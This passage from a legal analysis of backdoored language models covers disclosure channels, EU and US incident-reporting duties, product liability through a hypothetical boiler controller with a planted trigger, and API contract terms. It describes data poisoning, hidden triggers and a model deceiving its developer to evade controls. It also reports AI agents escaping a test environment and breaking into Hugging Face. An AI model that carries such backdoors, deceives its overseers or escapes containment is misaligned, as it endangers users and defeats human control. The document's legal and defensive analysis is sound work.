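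NVIDIA argues against giving identifiers to models, saying that the register exists for discrete, fixable weaknesses, while susceptibility to poisoning is common to all machine learning. This is a good reason not to register the general possibility of poisoning, but a weaker objection to registering a backdoor in one version of a model, which other users can avoid once they know about it. The argument isn't settled, and the CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026) record that participants at a July meeting reached no clear consensus on how far to change the programme.

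National response teams can help when a finder can't reach the provider or doesn't trust it. EU law requires each member state to name a team that coordinates disclosure, and people can anonymously report flaws in digital products and services to that team. In the United States, the CERT Coordination Center does similar work. These teams can contact several affected companies at once, but they generally can't force a provider to repair a model.

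The European Commission's AI Office has more power over providers, but not everyone can complain to it about a model. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes three channels. The general complaints form does not cover the obligations of general-purpose model providers. The second channel is for businesses that have built their own AI system on such a model and suspect its provider of breaking those obligations. The third lets people with a professional connection to a provider, such as engineers and contractors, report anonymously. A shop that built a customer chatbot on a rented model could use the second channel, but a shop whose staff only use a finished chatbot probably could not.

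A complaint may be worthwhile because the AI Office can obtain records that a finder could not, and those records might show who planted a backdoor. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 29 August 2026, some of them about security and independent evaluations. If a provider's answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate the model itself. If a company builds an AI system on its own model, amendments that the European Union adopted in 2026 let the office inspect premises, copy records and order the company to preserve data.

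Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, propose a reporting system designed for AI. Finders would fill in a standard report, and providers would run disclosure programmes that cover a wide range of flaws and promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers. A shared coordination centre would pass each report to all the companies it might affect. The system would suit backdoors well, because the finder could report a harmful behaviour without proving that anyone planted it or working out which other products contain it. But a central store of working triggers would be a valuable target for attackers, so the centre would need strong security.

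### What testers may do

Contracts limit testing more directly than criminal law does. In 2025, OpenAI's business terms barred customers from trying to discover the underlying components of its services and from extracting models. Anthropic's commercial terms barred reverse engineering, and Google's Gemini API terms barred trying to extract or replicate the underlying data or models. None of these clauses mentions backdoor tests. Sending ordinary prompts and counting bad answers is hard to describe as reverse engineering, but the term more easily fits searching through thousands of starting tokens or trying to make a model repeat its training data. A tester should read the current terms and ask for written permission that names the planned tests.

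American criminal law is a smaller risk for someone who sends prompts through a paid account. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person who is entitled to use a computer system doesn't break the federal hacking law merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. The case concerned a police database, so it doesn't settle every question about APIs. In 2022, the Justice Department also adopted a policy that federal prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. Neither the ruling nor the policy prevents a provider from closing an account or suing for breach of contract.

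In Europe, some testers have a firmer promise. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent external evaluators for their tests or for publishing the results. In return, evaluators must not do any of the following deliberately:

- disrupt the service without permission
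- misuse confidential user data
- endanger public safety
- use their findings to make threats

They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which can't delay publication by more than 30 business days (about six weeks) unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because publication would materially increase a serious risk. A provider could try to use this exception for a trigger that it can't yet block. Signatories also agree not to train their models on the evaluators' prompts or answers without permission, which helps keep the test prompts useful.

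The promise covers evaluators whom the company selects under published criteria. An ordinary customer who comes across a backdoor doesn't have this protection.

### When providers have to report

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reports that in July 2025 only China and the EU required companies to report incidents involving general-purpose AI. California passed its own law, SB 53, that September. The table shows the European and Californian duties most relevant to a backdoor.

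| Law | Event that counts | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most capable models | Serious incident | Without undue delay; the code of practice sets 2 to 15 days | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authority |
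| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Actively exploited vulnerability or severe incident | Early warning in 24 hours, full notification in 72, final report later | National response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through one platform |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, a suitable authority such as the police |

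The AI Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025). For the most capable models, the Act requires a report "without undue delay", and the code of practice sets deadlines. Signatories have two days to report disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for the other harms. Each period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, so a dated report from a user can start it. The code's drafters assumed that only about five to 15 companies would fall under these rules.

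The separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, has not yet taken effect in practice. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* page gives a start date of 2 August 2026, but the 2026 amendments postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, the duty will now apply from 2 December 2027 for most listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

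The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 and, according to Jones Day (2026), also cover products already on the market. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page says the final report is due 14 days after a fix becomes available for an exploited vulnerability, and within a month for a severe incident.

The Act covers hardware and software products together with their "remote data processing solutions", according to the definition reproduced in Springlex's *Article 14 Reporting obligations of manufacturers*. It therefore probably doesn't cover a model that a company offers only through an API, with no accompanying product. If the company also sells a coding tool that customers install and that needs the model to work, the remote service may count as part of the tool. A business that sells its own app built on someone else's API is itself a manufacturer,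 so it may have to report the backdoor if attackers exploit it through the app, even though the fault is in another company's model.

SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power. Critical safety incidents under the law include harm from a catastrophic risk, as well as loss of control of a model or unauthorised changes to its weights if either causes death or injury (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). The statute also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Mayer Brown (2025) describes the 15-day and 24-hour reporting deadlines. Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, according to the statute text published by CounselStack.

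### Whether a dormant backdoor counts

A provider that discovers a backdoor nobody has used generally doesn't have to report it as an incident under any of these laws. The AI Act's definition of an incident requires harm. The Cyber Resilience Act requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the vulnerability. Sorena, citing the Commission's guidance, notes that finding a flaw in good-faith testing isn't enough by itself. Most of SB 53's incident categories require death, injury or a catastrophe.

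The first of three possible exceptions is in the code of practice. Signatories send the AI Office a report explaining why their model's most serious risks are acceptable, and must update it if they have reason to think that this explanation no longer holds. Near misses, in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't, are among the grounds for an update. A dormant backdoor would be a strong case if it could help someone attack a power grid, but not if it promoted a brand of shoes. The company has a "reasonable" time to finish the update and then five business days to give it to the AI Office.

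The second exception depends on how the backdoor got into the model. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a severe incident includes one that is "capable of" harming a product's security, according to cyberresilienceact.eu. If an intruder broke into a company and altered the model inside a product covered by the Act, the break-in could be reportable within 24 hours even if nobody had used the trigger. It would be harder to describe the same backdoor as a severe incident if the model had learned it from poisoned web pages.

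Under SB 53, a secret loyalty that made a model deceive its developer might count as a critical safety incident even if no one was injured, but only if the deception also showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

Even an actual attack may fall outside the EU AI Act's reporting rules. OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act covered that incident but may not cover future ones. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the European Commission about their incidents before making them public, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. A finder can't count on a provider doing this, and should ask it in writing whether it has told any authority.

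### A sample timeline

Suppose a software company finds that a certain phrase makes its rented coding model add a command that downloads and runs an outside program. Several hosts offer the same model. The company has no reason to suspect the provider and sees no sign of an attack. It chooses a 45-day embargo, about as long as the code of practice lets signatories delay publication by a recognised evaluator.

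| Day | Action |
|---|---|
| 0 | The company finishes confirming the behaviour, saves its logs and moves its work to another model. It searches past requests for the phrase and past code for the command. |
| 1 | An independent tester reproduces the behaviour from a separate account. |
| 2 | The company sends the full report to the provider and the national response team, keeps back five working variants of the phrase, and proposes to publish on day 47. |
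| 5 | If the provider hasn't replied, the response team tries to reach it. |
| 9 | The provider confirms the behaviour and blocks the phrase. With the response team's help, it privately warns the hosts and asks them to do the same. |
| 16 | The provider tells other customers which version is affected and how to check code that the model has already written. It doesn't reveal the phrase. |
| 30 | The provider offers a replacement. The company tries the five variants and repeats its original backdoor tests. |
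| 47 | The company and the provider publish the finding with a CVE identifier. They leave out the phrase if other hosts still run the old version. |

If the variants still work on day 30, the company can extend the embargo by a few weeks, but it should then ask the provider to withdraw the model. If the provider refuses, the company can publish a warning on day 47 that names the affected version, describes the backdoor's effect and advises users to stop using the model. This protects other users without revealing the phrase to attackers.

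The plan changes if somebody exploits the backdoor. Suppose that on day 10 another customer discovers that an attacker has used the phrase to break into its servers, and tells the provider. The embargo should end that day, at least for the warning to users. If the Cyber Resilience Act covers the product, its manufacturer must send an early warning by day 11 and a full notification by day 13. If the break-in is serious enough and the provider has signed the code of practice, the provider's first report to the AI Office is due by day 15. The customer may also have a deadline, because European data protection law generally gives a business 72 hours to report a leak of personal data.

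## Who is liable for harm under European and American law

In Europe, a consumer injured by a backdoor can usually claim compensation from several of the companies that supplied the faulty product, whoever planted the backdoor. In the United States, the claim depends more on which company was careless. Under both systems, a business that has only lost money has a much weaker claim than a person with a physical injury.

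### A scalded customer

Suppose a heating company sells a controller for gas boilers. The controller runs on a language model that the company rents through an API from an intermediary, which fine-tuned a large provider's model to operate household appliances. The model has a backdoor that makes it heat the boiler's water far above the safe limit when it reads a certain phrase. The controller reads its owner's calendar to plan the heating, so an attacker sends the phrase in a calendar invitation to Anna, a customer. The water scalds her, and a burst pipe floods her home. Nobody can trace the attacker.

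The heating company is the user in this chain. The backdoor could have any of four origins: the provider planted it, an outsider poisoned the provider's training data, the intermediary planted it, or an intruder or rogue employee changed the weights on the provider's servers.

### What Anna can claim in Europe

Anna's main claim would rest on the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive. It makes manufacturers liable without fault, so Anna has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her damage, but not that anyone was careless.

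The directive covers products that first go on the market after 8 December 2026. (A correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December.) Older products stay under rules from 1985, which left it unclear whether software was a product. We assume that the controller and the model both go on sale in 2027.

| Loss | Can Anna or the company claim it under the directive? |
|---|---|
| Anna's burns, and her lost income while she recovers | Yes |
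| Her furniture | Yes |
| Family photos on a computer that the flood ruined | Yes, unless she can restore them at no cost |
| A laptop that she uses only for work | No |
| The controller itself | No |
| The heating company's refunds and lost sales | No |

The last row matters most for backdoors. Only people, not companies, can claim. The recitals (explanatory paragraphs) of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), as adopted, add that purely financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination do not create liability by themselves, and they distinguish destroying data from leaking it. The directive would therefore not help a shop whose coding model left a security hole for thieves, or customers whose records an agent emailed to a stranger. The customers could claim under data protection law, but the shop would have to rely on its contracts or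 on national rules about fault.

### Whom she can sue

Under the directive, software is a product even if the customer only uses it through the cloud, and a company that develops it is a manufacturer. Deutscher Bundestag's *Erste Lesung zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a summary of the German bill, confirms that the German government reads the rules as covering makers of AI systems. The recitals exclude information, such as the contents of an e-book. A provider might argue that a model's weights are only information, but a model that runs behind an API and controls a boiler does much more than store text.

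Anna can sue the heating company as the manufacturer of the controller. The company is also liable for defects in components it chose to build in, including an online service that the controller needs to work. She can also sue the manufacturer of the defective component. If that manufacturer is outside the EU, she can sue its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. She can claim the full amount from any liable company, which can then try to recover some of it from the others. No contract can limit what they owe her.

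**If the provider planted the backdoor**, both the provider and the heating company are liable to Anna, even though the provider deceived the heating company.

**If an outsider poisoned the training data**, the result is the same. Article 13 does not reduce a manufacturer's liability when a third party helped cause the damage, and the recitals give the example of someone exploiting a security vulnerability. The rule applies whether the third party poisoned the data or sent the invitation.

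**If the intermediary planted the backdoor**, the intermediary is liable. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it becomes a manufacturer. Computer Weekly's *Produkthaftung und KI* suggests that training an AI system on one's own data could be such a modification. Where product safety law sets no threshold, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and must create or increase a danger. A hidden command to overheat water would meet this test. The provider would normally escape liability, because its own model was sound. But "control" includes modifications a manufacturer authorises, so Anna could argue that, by selling a fine-tuning service, the provider authorised the intermediary's changes. The provider would reply that it never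 agreed to a backdoor.

Someone who is liable only as a modifier can escape liability by proving that the defect lies in a part of the product that the modification did not affect. This is hard for an innocent intermediary that fine-tuned the model, because fine-tuning usually changes many weights slightly, leaving no obvious unaffected part. Its best evidence would be that the same phrase also triggers the backdoor in the provider's original model. If it sold the model under its own name, however, it may be liable as a manufacturer anyway.

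If an intruder or employee changed the weights after release, the provider might argue that the model was safe when it went on the market. That is normally a defence, but not when the defect comes from software still within the manufacturer's control. A provider that runs the model on its own servers and can update it at any time will struggle to claim that it had given up control.

The directive does not apply to the developer of the original model if the model was free and open-source and the developer released it outside any commercial activity. A company that builds the model into a commercial product is still liable for its defects.

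### Proving the defect

Earlier tests could show what a model did but not who had planted the behaviour. Anna can largely avoid that problem because she doesn't have to prove that there was a backdoor. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, which includes security. A boiler controller that produces scalding water in ordinary use has obviously malfunctioned, so the court must presume that it is defective unless the defendant rebuts the presumption. Once a defect is established, the court also presumes that it caused the damage if such defects typically cause that kind of damage.

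A claim against the provider is harder, since Anna has to trace the malfunction to the model rather than to a faulty valve or the heating company's own code. If her evidence makes the claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. It can require the defendant to compile new documents from its records, and can protect trade secrets by restricting who sees them. If the defendant does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.

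If the case is still too complex, she may only have to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The recitals name machine learning as a source of such complexity and say that a claimant need not explain how an AI system works internally. Her case could also help other victims, because a court may find a product defective if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. Customers who call the same version of a model through an API could argue that this rule applies to them.

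Germany has gone further by allowing courts to order disclosure from suppliers and software companies that are not parties to the case, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Under the new law, an independent expert will be able to examine source code or training data without the other side seeing it, at least at first. This could give a court the evidence about a model's origins that an API user lacks. But a company outside the case can refuse to reveal its own trade secrets, and its refusal does not create a presumption of defect. Anna would therefore do better to sue both the heating company and the provider than to sue only the heating company and ask the provider for records.

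An injured person has three years to sue from the time she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the identity of a company liable for it. Her right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product went on the market, even if the backdoor lay dormant for most of that time. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period.

### The defence that nobody could have found it

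A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what the company itself knew.

The strength of this defence depends on the kind of backdoor. Microsoft's scanner found most of the fixed-reply backdoors in the company's own tests, so a provider with a backdoor of that type could hardly argue that no detection method existed. The defence is much stronger for a backdoor protected by a digital signature, although someone with the weights might still notice the signature check. A provider that planted the backdoor itself could not credibly claim that nobody could know about it.

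The heating company never had the weights, so it could not have run Microsoft's scanner. But the defence depends on whether the state of knowledge allowed the defect to be discovered, not on what a particular buyer had permission to inspect. On that reading, the company could owe Anna compensation for a backdoor that the provider could have found but it could not. It would then have to recover the money from the provider. No court has yet applied the rule to a language model.

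The defence depends on the state of knowledge when the product went on the market or while the manufacturer controlled it. If a court looks at the whole period of control, a provider that still runs the model cannot argue that tests were poor at release once better ones have appeared. Once someone has reported a working trigger, the defence is very weak for any later injury. Manufacturers also remain liable if a missing security update makes their product unsafe, although the directive does not itself oblige them to supply updates.

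The defence is not available in every EU member state. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey of all 27 by the law firm Reed Smith, reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it for everything except genetic engineering products.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. When Reed Smith wrote in August, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany published its law on 27 October. The delay could affect Anna because a directive binds governments, and she generally can't enforce it against a company until her country has passed its own law. Until then, a court can only interpret existing national rules in line with the directive as far as their wording allows.

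### Duties under the AI Act

Authorities enforce the EU's AI Act with fines, but the Act gives Anna no separate right to compensation. The European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025. A breach of the AI Act could still help her, because courts must presume a product is defective if it violates a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage she suffered.

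Article 15 of the Act comes closest to a rule about backdoors. It requires high-risk AI systems to include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and model poisoning (tampering with pre-trained components). The controller would probably be high-risk if the model acts as a safety component of a boiler that needs outside safety certification.

The duty would then fall on the heating company. A manufacturer that sells such a system as part of its product, under its own name, is the system's provider under the Act, even if it rents the model from someone else. Under Article 25, a company can also become the provider of a high-risk system in three other ways:

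- It puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It gives an ordinary AI system a new purpose that makes it high-risk.

A professional who uses the finished system, such as a landlord with controllers in 50 flats, is a deployer. Deployers of a high-risk system must follow its instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system is dangerous, they must stop using it and tell the provider. The Act does not require them to test for backdoors. Anna uses the controller privately, so she has none of these duties.

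None of these high-risk duties applies yet, because the 2026 amendments postponed them along with the reporting duty, as Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* describes. For AI inside regulated products, such as the boiler, they will start on 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. If the water scalds Anna in 2027, she can rely on the Product Liability Directive but cannot point to a breach of Article 15.

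The duties of companies that provide general-purpose models were not postponed and have applied since August 2025. These companies must document their models, give technical information to businesses that build on them and publish a summary of their training data. For the most capable models, they must also run adversarial tests, reduce serious risks and protect the models and their infrastructure against cyberattacks. This protection makes it harder for an intruder to change the weights, but the training data summary is far too general to reveal 250 poisoned documents.

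An intermediary that fine-tunes a general-purpose model rarely takes on these duties. Commission guidelines from 2025 suggest treating it as the provider of a new model only if its modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. An intermediary can plant a backdoor with a tiny fraction of that, as the experiment with 90 poisoned examples showed. It could therefore be liable to Anna as a manufacturer while having no duties as a model provider under the AI Act.

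### Negligence in the United States

Suppose instead that Anna lives in the United States. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 law review article, Ramakrishnan concludes that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. (A tort is a wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the victim can sue.) Anna would have to prove that a company owed her a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused her injury.

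The duty is usually easy to establish when someone is physically hurt, and it can include guarding against other people's crimes. Ramakrishnan cites a Florida case about anthrax, in which the court held that whoever possesses such a material has a duty to protect it from thieves who might use it to kill. Ramakrishnan applies the same reasoning to a developer that lets an insider steal a dangerous model. The reasoning would also apply to a developer whose poor security lets an insider alter a model.

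The table compares what Anna would need in each system. The American column covers negligence and deliberate wrongdoing, and leaves out product liability.

| Who planted the backdoor | Companies liable without fault in Europe | What Anna would have to prove in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| The provider | The provider and the heating company, and possibly the intermediary | The provider acted deliberately, which could also bring punitive damages |
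| An outsider who poisoned the data | The same | The provider was careless in screening its data or testing the model |
| The intermediary | The intermediary and the heating company; the provider only if it authorised the modification | The intermediary acted deliberately, or the heating company was careless in choosing it |
| An intruder or employee at the provider | The provider and the heating company, and possibly the intermediary | The provider was careless in protecting the weights or supervising its staff |

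An employer is not automatically liable for an employee's sabotage, because sabotage usually falls outside the job. Anna could argue that the company supervised the employee badly. In *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), New York's highest court allowed such a claim against an investment bank that knew or should have known an employee was likely to commit fraud.

Carelessness may be hard to prove when the provider holds the evidence. Ramakrishnan proposes that a plaintiff who shows that a model clearly malfunctioned should be able to take the case to a jury without other evidence of carelessness. Many states already have a similar rule in product liability. The proposed rule would suit Anna's case well, but no court has to adopt it.

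She must also show that the careless act itself caused her injury. If the provider skipped a safety test, for example, she must show that the test would have prevented the injury. Gabriel Weil, another legal scholar, argues that victims will struggle to prove this because models are so opaque. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax this requirement when the ordinary rules would leave a class of victims without a remedy. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court held that if an act is negligent because it raises the risk of a certain accident, and that accident happens, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it.

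Negligence law offers the heating company much less, because it generally imposes no duty to protect strangers from purely financial loss. A company that loses sales because a backdoor embarrassed it would normally have to sue for breach of contract, and it may have no contract with the original provider. Ramakrishnan also notes that a company may have no tort claim for the cost of investigating a model that repeatedly entered its database without damaging anything. The article proposes a new duty not to carelessly release AI agents that do things that would be crimes or deliberate torts if a person did them. A backdoored agent that steals or commits fraud would fit that description.

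American developers also have less to gain from saying that nobody could have found the defect. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer argued in its defence that a model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers say instead that they took reasonable precautions. If a developer admitted that it had released a dangerous model it could not control, a jury might be persuaded to award punitive damages. A provider whose model contained a criminal's well-hidden backdoor has a better excuse, but it would still have to defend its decision to let that model control boilers.

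### Whether a model is a product

Many American states hold sellers liable for some defective products without proof of carelessness. Anna's controller is a physical product, so she can use these rules against the heating company wherever they apply. Whether she can also use them against the model's provider depends on whether the model counts as a product, which American law has not settled.

Ramakrishnan describes court rulings for and against treating software as a product. In 2025, at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which later settled, a federal court in Florida decided that a chatbot was a product. A Missouri appeals court decided the same about Lyft's ride-hailing app. A California state court held that social media platforms were not products, but allowed negligence claims against them to continue.

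If a court treats the model as a product, liability depends partly on the type of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, and a seller can be liable for it however careful it was. Ramakrishnan doubts that this category fits the ordinary flaws of AI models. It may better fit a backdoor planted by an outsider, because the developer never intended its model to have one. The developer could argue that it trained the model exactly as planned, on data that happened to be poisoned.

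Otherwise Anna would probably have to claim that the design was defective. Under one test, a design is defective unless its benefits outweigh its risks, taking account of safer alternatives. Under the standard California jury instruction, the company has to prove that they do once Anna has shown that the design harmed her. A backdoor has no benefit, so the company would try to focus the case on its whole training method and the cost of a safer one.

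Product liability also leaves gaps because it depends on the sale or commercial distribution of a product. It does not cover harm from a model that a developer uses only internally, and it may not cover harm from one that a developer gives away with no commercial motive. Ramakrishnan therefore argues that product liability can add to negligence law but not replace it.

### Lenovo and OpenAI

Government lawyers can act under consumer protection law even if no victim sues. The closest precedent for a hidden flaw in supplied software is the computer maker Lenovo's September 2017 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and 32 states.

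Lenovo had sold hundreds of thousands of laptops with VisualDiscovery, an advertising program from Superfish. The program replaced encrypted websites' security certificates with its own so that it could insert adverts into the pages. It used the same key on every laptop, protected by an easily cracked password. An attacker with the key could impersonate a bank's website without triggering a browser warning.

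Lenovo had not written the program or intended the flaw. The FTC still accused it of unfair practices, partly for failing to take reasonable steps to check the security of third-party software. Lenovo admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to get customers' consent before installing such software, to run a security programme with outside audits for 20 years, and to pay the states $3.5 million.

The heating company is in a similar position, since it also sold customers a product containing another company's software. But the FTC argued that Lenovo could have found the flaw with inexpensive, readily available checks, and such checks would not find most backdoors. The settlement also does not bind later courts. The case therefore supports a duty to make reasonable checks on suppliers' software, but not to find everything hidden in it.

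California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, after the July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The suit concerns the company's own models and does not involve a backdoor. The state says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

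IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that California accuses OpenAI of breaking the state's law against unfair and fraudulent business practices, partly by misleading the public about safety. The state also claims that OpenAI's testing was a public nuisance, meaning that it harmed or endangered a whole community. According to the complaint, OpenAI had told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. California wants court orders, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI says that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards. No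 court has ruled on the claims.

If California wins, a state could use the same argument against a provider that knew its training data or weights were badly protected. The state would not have to show that the provider wanted the harm or identify who planted the backdoor. Published experiments have made poisoning foreseeable in general, but California relies on a record of specific incidents, so a provider that had seen no sign of trouble would be much harder to hold liable. The penalties would not go to Anna, who would need her own claim.

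A few state statutes also affect her case. Ramakrishnan lists a California law under which companies that develop, modify or use AI cannot defend themselves by saying that the AI acted autonomously. They can still dispute what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable and who else was at fault. Other new laws let people sue over companion chatbots, or require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. None of these laws is aimed at hidden triggers in a boiler controller.

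### Does a user who skipped the tests share the blame?

Suppose the heating company never ran the tests described earlier. In Europe this hardly affects Anna's claim. The company owes her the same compensation whether or not it tested the model, and the provider can't use the missing tests to pay her less. Under the directive, only the fault of the injured person, or of someone that person is responsible for, can reduce a company's liability, and Anna isn't responsible for the heating company.

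The recitals give the example of an injured person who carelessly failed to install an update. Someone who rents a model for personal use and is hurt by it might face a similar argument that they should have tested it. But the manufacturer supplies an update as a fix and expects it to work, whereas the customer has to find and run a backdoor test, which may well miss the problem.

Depending on the companies' contracts and national law, the omission can matter later, when they divide the cost between themselves. The provider might argue that the heating company should have tested the model before connecting it to a boiler, and the heating company might reply that only the provider had the weights.

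In the United States, carelessness affects the main claim, so the question matters more. In 1947, the judge Learned Hand proposed a well-known way to think about it. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm and L is the size of the loss. For an imperfect test, P should include only the harm that the test would prevent.

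In an example with invented numbers, an injury like Anna's would cost $2 million, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a backdoor causing one. A test that finds 8% of such backdoors would prevent an average of $160 of harm. A 20-query scan costs very little in API fees, but an engineer may need days to choose suitable prompts, run clean controls and investigate false alarms, so skipping the scan would be reasonable on these figures. If the chance were 1 in 20 and the test found 80% of the backdoors, it would prevent an average of $80,000 of harm, and skipping it would be hard to defend. Nobody knows the real figures, so each side's expert could choose numbers that support that side's case.

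A fixed temperature limit in the controller, which the model cannot change, is a much better precaution than a backdoor test. It would cost little and stop almost every injury of this kind, including those caused by ordinary mistakes from a model with no backdoor. A jury would have more reason to blame the heating company for leaving out the limit than for skipping the test.

Even if the company should have tested, someone has to show that testing would have prevented the injury. Ordinarily, they must show that this is more likely than not. A test that finds 8% of backdoors does not meet that standard, although a court could relax it as in *Zuchowicz*. If the provider has kept the old version of the model, the parties may not have to rely on average detection rates, because experts can run the skipped test on that version and see whether it would have raised an alarm. The test must be one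 that was available at the time, and the experts must not use their knowledge of the trigger to design it.

If the heating company's own property were damaged and it sued the provider, its share of the fault would reduce its compensation in most states. If it were 20% at fault for a $1 million loss, it would receive $800,000. Many states give a claimant nothing once its share of the fault reaches or passes half. Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina and Virginia still generally deny compensation to a claimant who was at fault at all, so the company could receive nothing if a court there blamed it for skipping tests.

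Dividing the fault can also reduce what Anna receives. Suppose her damages are $500,000 and a jury assigns 60% of the fault to the untraceable attacker, 25% to the provider and 15% to the heating company. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, she would receive $200,000. Other states would make a careless company cover the attacker's share if it had a duty to protect her from such an attack. Under the European directive, she could claim the full amount from either company.

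If a user runs a test and ignores an alarm, Anna can show that it knew of a possible danger, which is much worse for the user than never having tested. Ramakrishnan warns that liability can for this reason discourage companies from investigating their products. The heating company can protect itself by deciding before the test how it will respond to an alarm, and by recording what it does after one.

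## Dividing responsibility in contracts and regulation

The law gives a business little protection against purely financial loss, so what it can recover after a backdoor causes harm usually depends on its contracts. Large providers' standard API contracts allow very little recovery, and none of the three compared here mentions backdoors.

### What standard API contracts say

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as they stood in November 2026, offer the service "as is", with no promise that its answers are accurate or error-free. The customer must decide whether an answer suits its purpose and whether a person should review it first. OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 promises slightly more, guaranteeing that the service will match its documentation in all material respects. Google Cloud disclaims every warranty that its agreement does not expressly give, according to ConductAtlas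 (2026), which tracks companies' terms.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most that the provider will normally pay | Fees from the previous 12 months | Fees from the previous 12 months | Fees from the previous 12 months |
| Claims against the customer that the provider will cover | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
| Claims against the provider that the customer must cover | Those over the customer's data or forbidden uses | Those over the customer's data, forbidden uses or any application it builds | Those over the customer's data, forbidden uses or any application it builds |

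The last two rows describe indemnities, which are promises to pay for claims brought by outsiders. The providers' indemnities apply if, for example, an author sues a customer over copied text, but not if a customer's own clients sue over stolen records. Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* describes a similar promise that covers only certain intellectual property claims. To be covered, customers who can configure the safety systems themselves must also have put the required safeguards in place.

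The customer's own indemnity could be expensive. Suppose the heating company had rented its model directly from OpenAI, and Anna sued OpenAI over her burns. Because the controller is an application built on the API, OpenAI could ask the heating company to cover OpenAI's legal costs and any damages. The cap would not limit this amount. A court might refuse to enforce the indemnity if OpenAI had planted the backdoor. Google Cloud has a similar clause, but it excludes claims that arise from Google's breach of the agreement.

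A provider that plants a backdoor gets the least protection from these contracts. OpenAI's cap does not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026) shows the same exceptions in the version dated January 2026. Anthropic's terms have no such exception, but they apply only as far as the law permits. Californian law generally governs for customers outside Europe, and in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the state's Supreme Court held that a contract cannot limit damages for wilful injury.

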